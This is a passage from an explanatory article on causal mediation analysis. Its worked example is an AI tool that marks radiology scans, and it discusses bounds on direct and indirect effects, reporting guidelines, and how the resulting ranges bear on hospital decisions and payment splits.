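Robins and Richardson derived the general formula in 2010 and called the bounds sharp, meaning that no narrower range would be correct. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* derives the same formula from the limits on overlap (Fréchet inequalities). It describes the bounds as valid but not necessarily sharp, because adding the limits for separate terms can give too wide a range. This disagreement doesn't matter for the scan rates, since for each end of the range one can describe a group of radiologists who would produce it.

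The radiologists at the lower end would be very odd, however. They would find 15% of tumours in a single look at a marked scan, all in scans they would have looked at again anyway, and they would miss those same tumours on the second look.

A hospital might reasonably rule this out by assuming that a second look at a marked scan never misses a tumour that a single look would have found. The mean of Y(1, M(0)) is then at least 0.15, and the pure direct effect is at least 0.02. The upper end of the range doesn't change.

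An analyst can also drop the assumption about confounding and rely only on the random assignment of marks. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* gives a formula for this case, which the statistician Arvid Sjölander published in 2009. With the scan rates, the four sets of assumptions give:

| Assumptions, besides randomised marks | Pure direct effect | Total indirect effect, % of total |
|---|---|---|
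| No unmeasured confounding, and cross-world independence | 0.15 | 68% |
| No unmeasured confounding, and a second look at a marked scan never loses a tumour | 0.02 to 0.22 | 54% to 96% |
| No unmeasured confounding | −0.13 to 0.22 | 54% to 127% |
| None | −0.13 to 0.815 | −72% to 127% |

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* recommends reporting the single estimate with two ranges, one that drops only the assumption of cross-world independence and one that also allows unmeasured confounding. Its example uses data from a trial of 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy, limited to the 530 whose initial skin-prick test was negative. In this group, eating peanuts lowered the risk of allergy from 13.7% to 1.9%, a reduction of 11.8 percentage points. The estimated direct effect, the part of the reduction that didn't pass through a measured change in the immune system, was 6.6 percentage points.

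Dropping the assumption of cross-world independence gave a range that was mostly positive but included zero. Also allowing for unmeasured confounding widened the range to about −0.32 to 0.41. According to the paper, unmeasured confounding is likely in this trial, so the 0.066 estimate seems a weak basis for any claim about how peanuts protect infants.

Similar bounds exist for more complex cases. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Phiri (2014), in *Bounds to Evaluate the Pure/natural Direct Effect without Cross-world Counterfactual Independence*, allow the exposure to change a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, as the marks changed alertness. In that example, their bounds on the pure direct effect are −0.12 and 0.28. Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, extend the bounds to mediators with more than two levels. A hospital could use their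 version if it recorded second looks as absent, brief or thorough.

### Evidence that would narrow the bounds

More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range of −0.13 to 0.22, because the calculation already treats every rate as exact. To narrow it, the hospital would need evidence about which radiologists would have looked again without a mark.

Robins and Richardson point out that their upper and lower bounds meet if everyone responds the same way without the exposure. Suppose radiologists looked again at an unmarked scan if and only if the patient had a family history of cancer. The hospital would then know M(0) for every patient, including those whose scans the AI marked, and could calculate the pure direct effect exactly from the detection rates within the two groups, as long as nothing else confounded those rates. Radiologists' real habits are less regular, but anything that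 predicts them well should narrow the range.

Another possibility is to divide the AI output itself. Robins and Richardson discuss smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in smoke don't affect blood pressure, then the pure direct effect of smoking is the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes. Researchers could in principle measure this effect in a trial.

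A mark could similarly consist of a prompt for the radiologist to look again and a pointer to where the tumour might be. A trial could compare scans with both, each alone, or neither. If the pointer never causes a second look and the prompt helps only by causing one, the detection rate with the pointer alone is the mean of Y(1, M(0)).

The first condition is doubtful because a circle around a possible tumour would probably make most radiologists look again. Robins and Richardson admit that some of these imagined interventions are far-fetched. Still, the trial would measure the effect of a less prominent mark, which might be more useful to know than the pure direct effect.

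### A model report

For the scan example, a report could look like this. The ranges in brackets drop cross-world independence but still assume no unmeasured confounding.

| Item | Scan example |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The same scan with and without a mark |
| Human response | A second look, after the first glance and before the verdict |
| Outcome and scale | Chance of finding the tumour, compared by subtraction |
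| Total effect | 0.475 (from 0.13 to 0.605) |
| Reference level for the CDE | No second look |
| CDE | 0.05 |
| INTref | 0.10 [−0.18 to 0.17] |
| INTmed | 0.25 [0.035 to 0.735] |
| PIE | 0.075 [−0.13 to 0.22] |
| Total indirect effect | 68% of the total effect [54% to 127%] |
| Mark's share of the combined gain, over orderings | 7% to 79% if an omitted second look doesn't happen; 71% to 82% if the radiologist decides |
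| Assumptions | Randomised marks; second looks unrelated to how easily the tumour shows; required second looks as careful as voluntary ones |
| Left out | False alarms; changes in skill or trust over time |

The mediated interaction is positive throughout its range, so even without assuming cross-world independence, the hospital can conclude that some of the benefit requires the mark both to prompt a second look and to help during it. The reference interaction and the pure indirect effect, however, could each be negative.

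AGReMA is a guideline for reporting mediation studies. Its long form has 25 items, according to *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies*. *Development of A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses (AGReMA)* describes a plan to choose the items through a review of published studies, a Delphi process (in which experts comment on proposals over several rounds) and a consensus meeting. *A systematic review of mediation analysis frameworks* says that a report should include a diagram of the assumed causes, explain how the researchers handled missing data and give a reason for expecting mediation.

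The model report still needs a diagram with arrows from the mark to the second look, from the second look to detection, and directly from the mark to detection. The diagram should also show possible confounders, such as how visible the tumour is, which the systematic review found that studies commonly left out. The report also needs a description of what happened to scans with no record of whether anyone looked again. A log of mouse movements, for instance, could miss a radiologist who kept looking at the screen without moving the mouse.

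With real data, every estimate would also need an interval for sampling error, including the effect of the mark on second looks (0.50) and the effect of a second look on detection (0.15 without a mark and 0.65 with one). Most studies in the systematic review gave no estimate for the link between mediator and outcome and no measure of uncertainty for either link. Most also didn't refer to a protocol. A protocol is particularly important when a report contains shares, because an analyst who chooses the game after seeing the results can choose a favourable one.

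The timing of the measurements also matters. Schuler and colleagues cite a review in which more than half of the mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time. If a hospital asked radiologists after the verdict whether they had looked again, those who had found a tumour might remember their second look better, which would inflate the estimated effect of second looks.

### Do wide ranges help anyone decide?

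A manager who reads that the mark's share is between 7% and 79% may feel that the analyst hasn't answered the question. Andrews and Didelez report the same complaint in statistics, where people often regard wide bounds that contain zero as uninformative. Some authors prefer a sensitivity analysis, which uses prior knowledge to limit how badly an assumption could fail. Andrews and Didelez still consider it good practice to report the bounds where possible, because they show what the data imply without that knowledge.

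The assumption that a second look never loses a tumour removed the negative part of the range for the direct effect. A report should give the range both with and without this assumption, since readers may not accept it.

Even a wide range can settle a decision. Suppose a supplier offers a quieter mark that helps just as much but doesn't prompt second looks, so its benefit is the pure direct effect. The hospital can expect to find between 130 fewer and 220 more tumours per 1,000 scans. If it needs at least 250 more to justify the cost, it should decline. If it needs 100 more, the range doesn't settle the decision, and the hospital should test the quieter mark before buying. The single estimate of 150 would have supported buying it in that case, but that estimate depends on an assumption that no ordinary trial can check.

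Many decisions don't require either range:

| Decision | Quantity | Scan example, per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the marks | Total effect | 475 more tumours found |
| Whether the marks are still worthwhile if the hospital forbids second looks | Portion eliminated | 425 of the 475 lost, 50 left |
| Whether the marks are still worthwhile if the hospital requires second looks | Portion eliminated | −75, so the effect rises to 550 |
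| How to divide a payment or damages | A stated rule | Depends on the rule |

Miles notes that the portion eliminated (the total effect minus the CDE) has a useful policy interpretation even though it isn't a measure of mediation. The portion is negative under a rule requiring second looks because the marks help more when everybody looks again.

The portion eliminated is 425 tumours. A ban on second looks would reduce detections by 455 with the marks in place, but it would also reduce detections without marks by 30, from 130 to 100, and the portion eliminated is the difference between these two reductions. A hospital deciding whether to renew the software after a ban needs the 425, while one deciding whether to introduce the ban needs the 455.

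### Can people game the ranges?

A supplier could quote only the upper end of a range, or report only the game whose range is 71% to 82%. Someone facing a claim for damages has the opposite incentive, and could add unlikely conventions to widen the range to 0% to 100%, then argue that nobody can say what the software did. Either side could also change the result by splitting a cause into several parts.

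A single percentage is open to most of the same tricks, and the reader is less likely to notice them. A supplier who reports 76% has chosen a game and a weighting of the orders. A report that gives both ends of the range for both games at least shows what the supplier could have chosen. The person who wants to create doubt is harder to answer, because the range over conventions is wide. The best reply is to report the total effect as well, since it does not depend on the ordering. The lack of a unique way to divide the 475 extra detections is no reason to doubt that the marks caused them.

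For pay and liability, people sometimes do have to divide an amount of money, so the parties or the law should state the rule before anyone knows the results. The rule has to specify what counts as a contributor, what it means for each to be absent, and how to weight the orders in which contributors are added. If a hospital and its software supplier agree to split a $100,000 bonus by Shapley value, the supplier receives about $43,000 if omitting the second look means it doesn't happen, and $76,000 if it means the radiologist decides. Further study of the scans couldn't show which amount is correct, so the contract has to specify what omitting the second look means.
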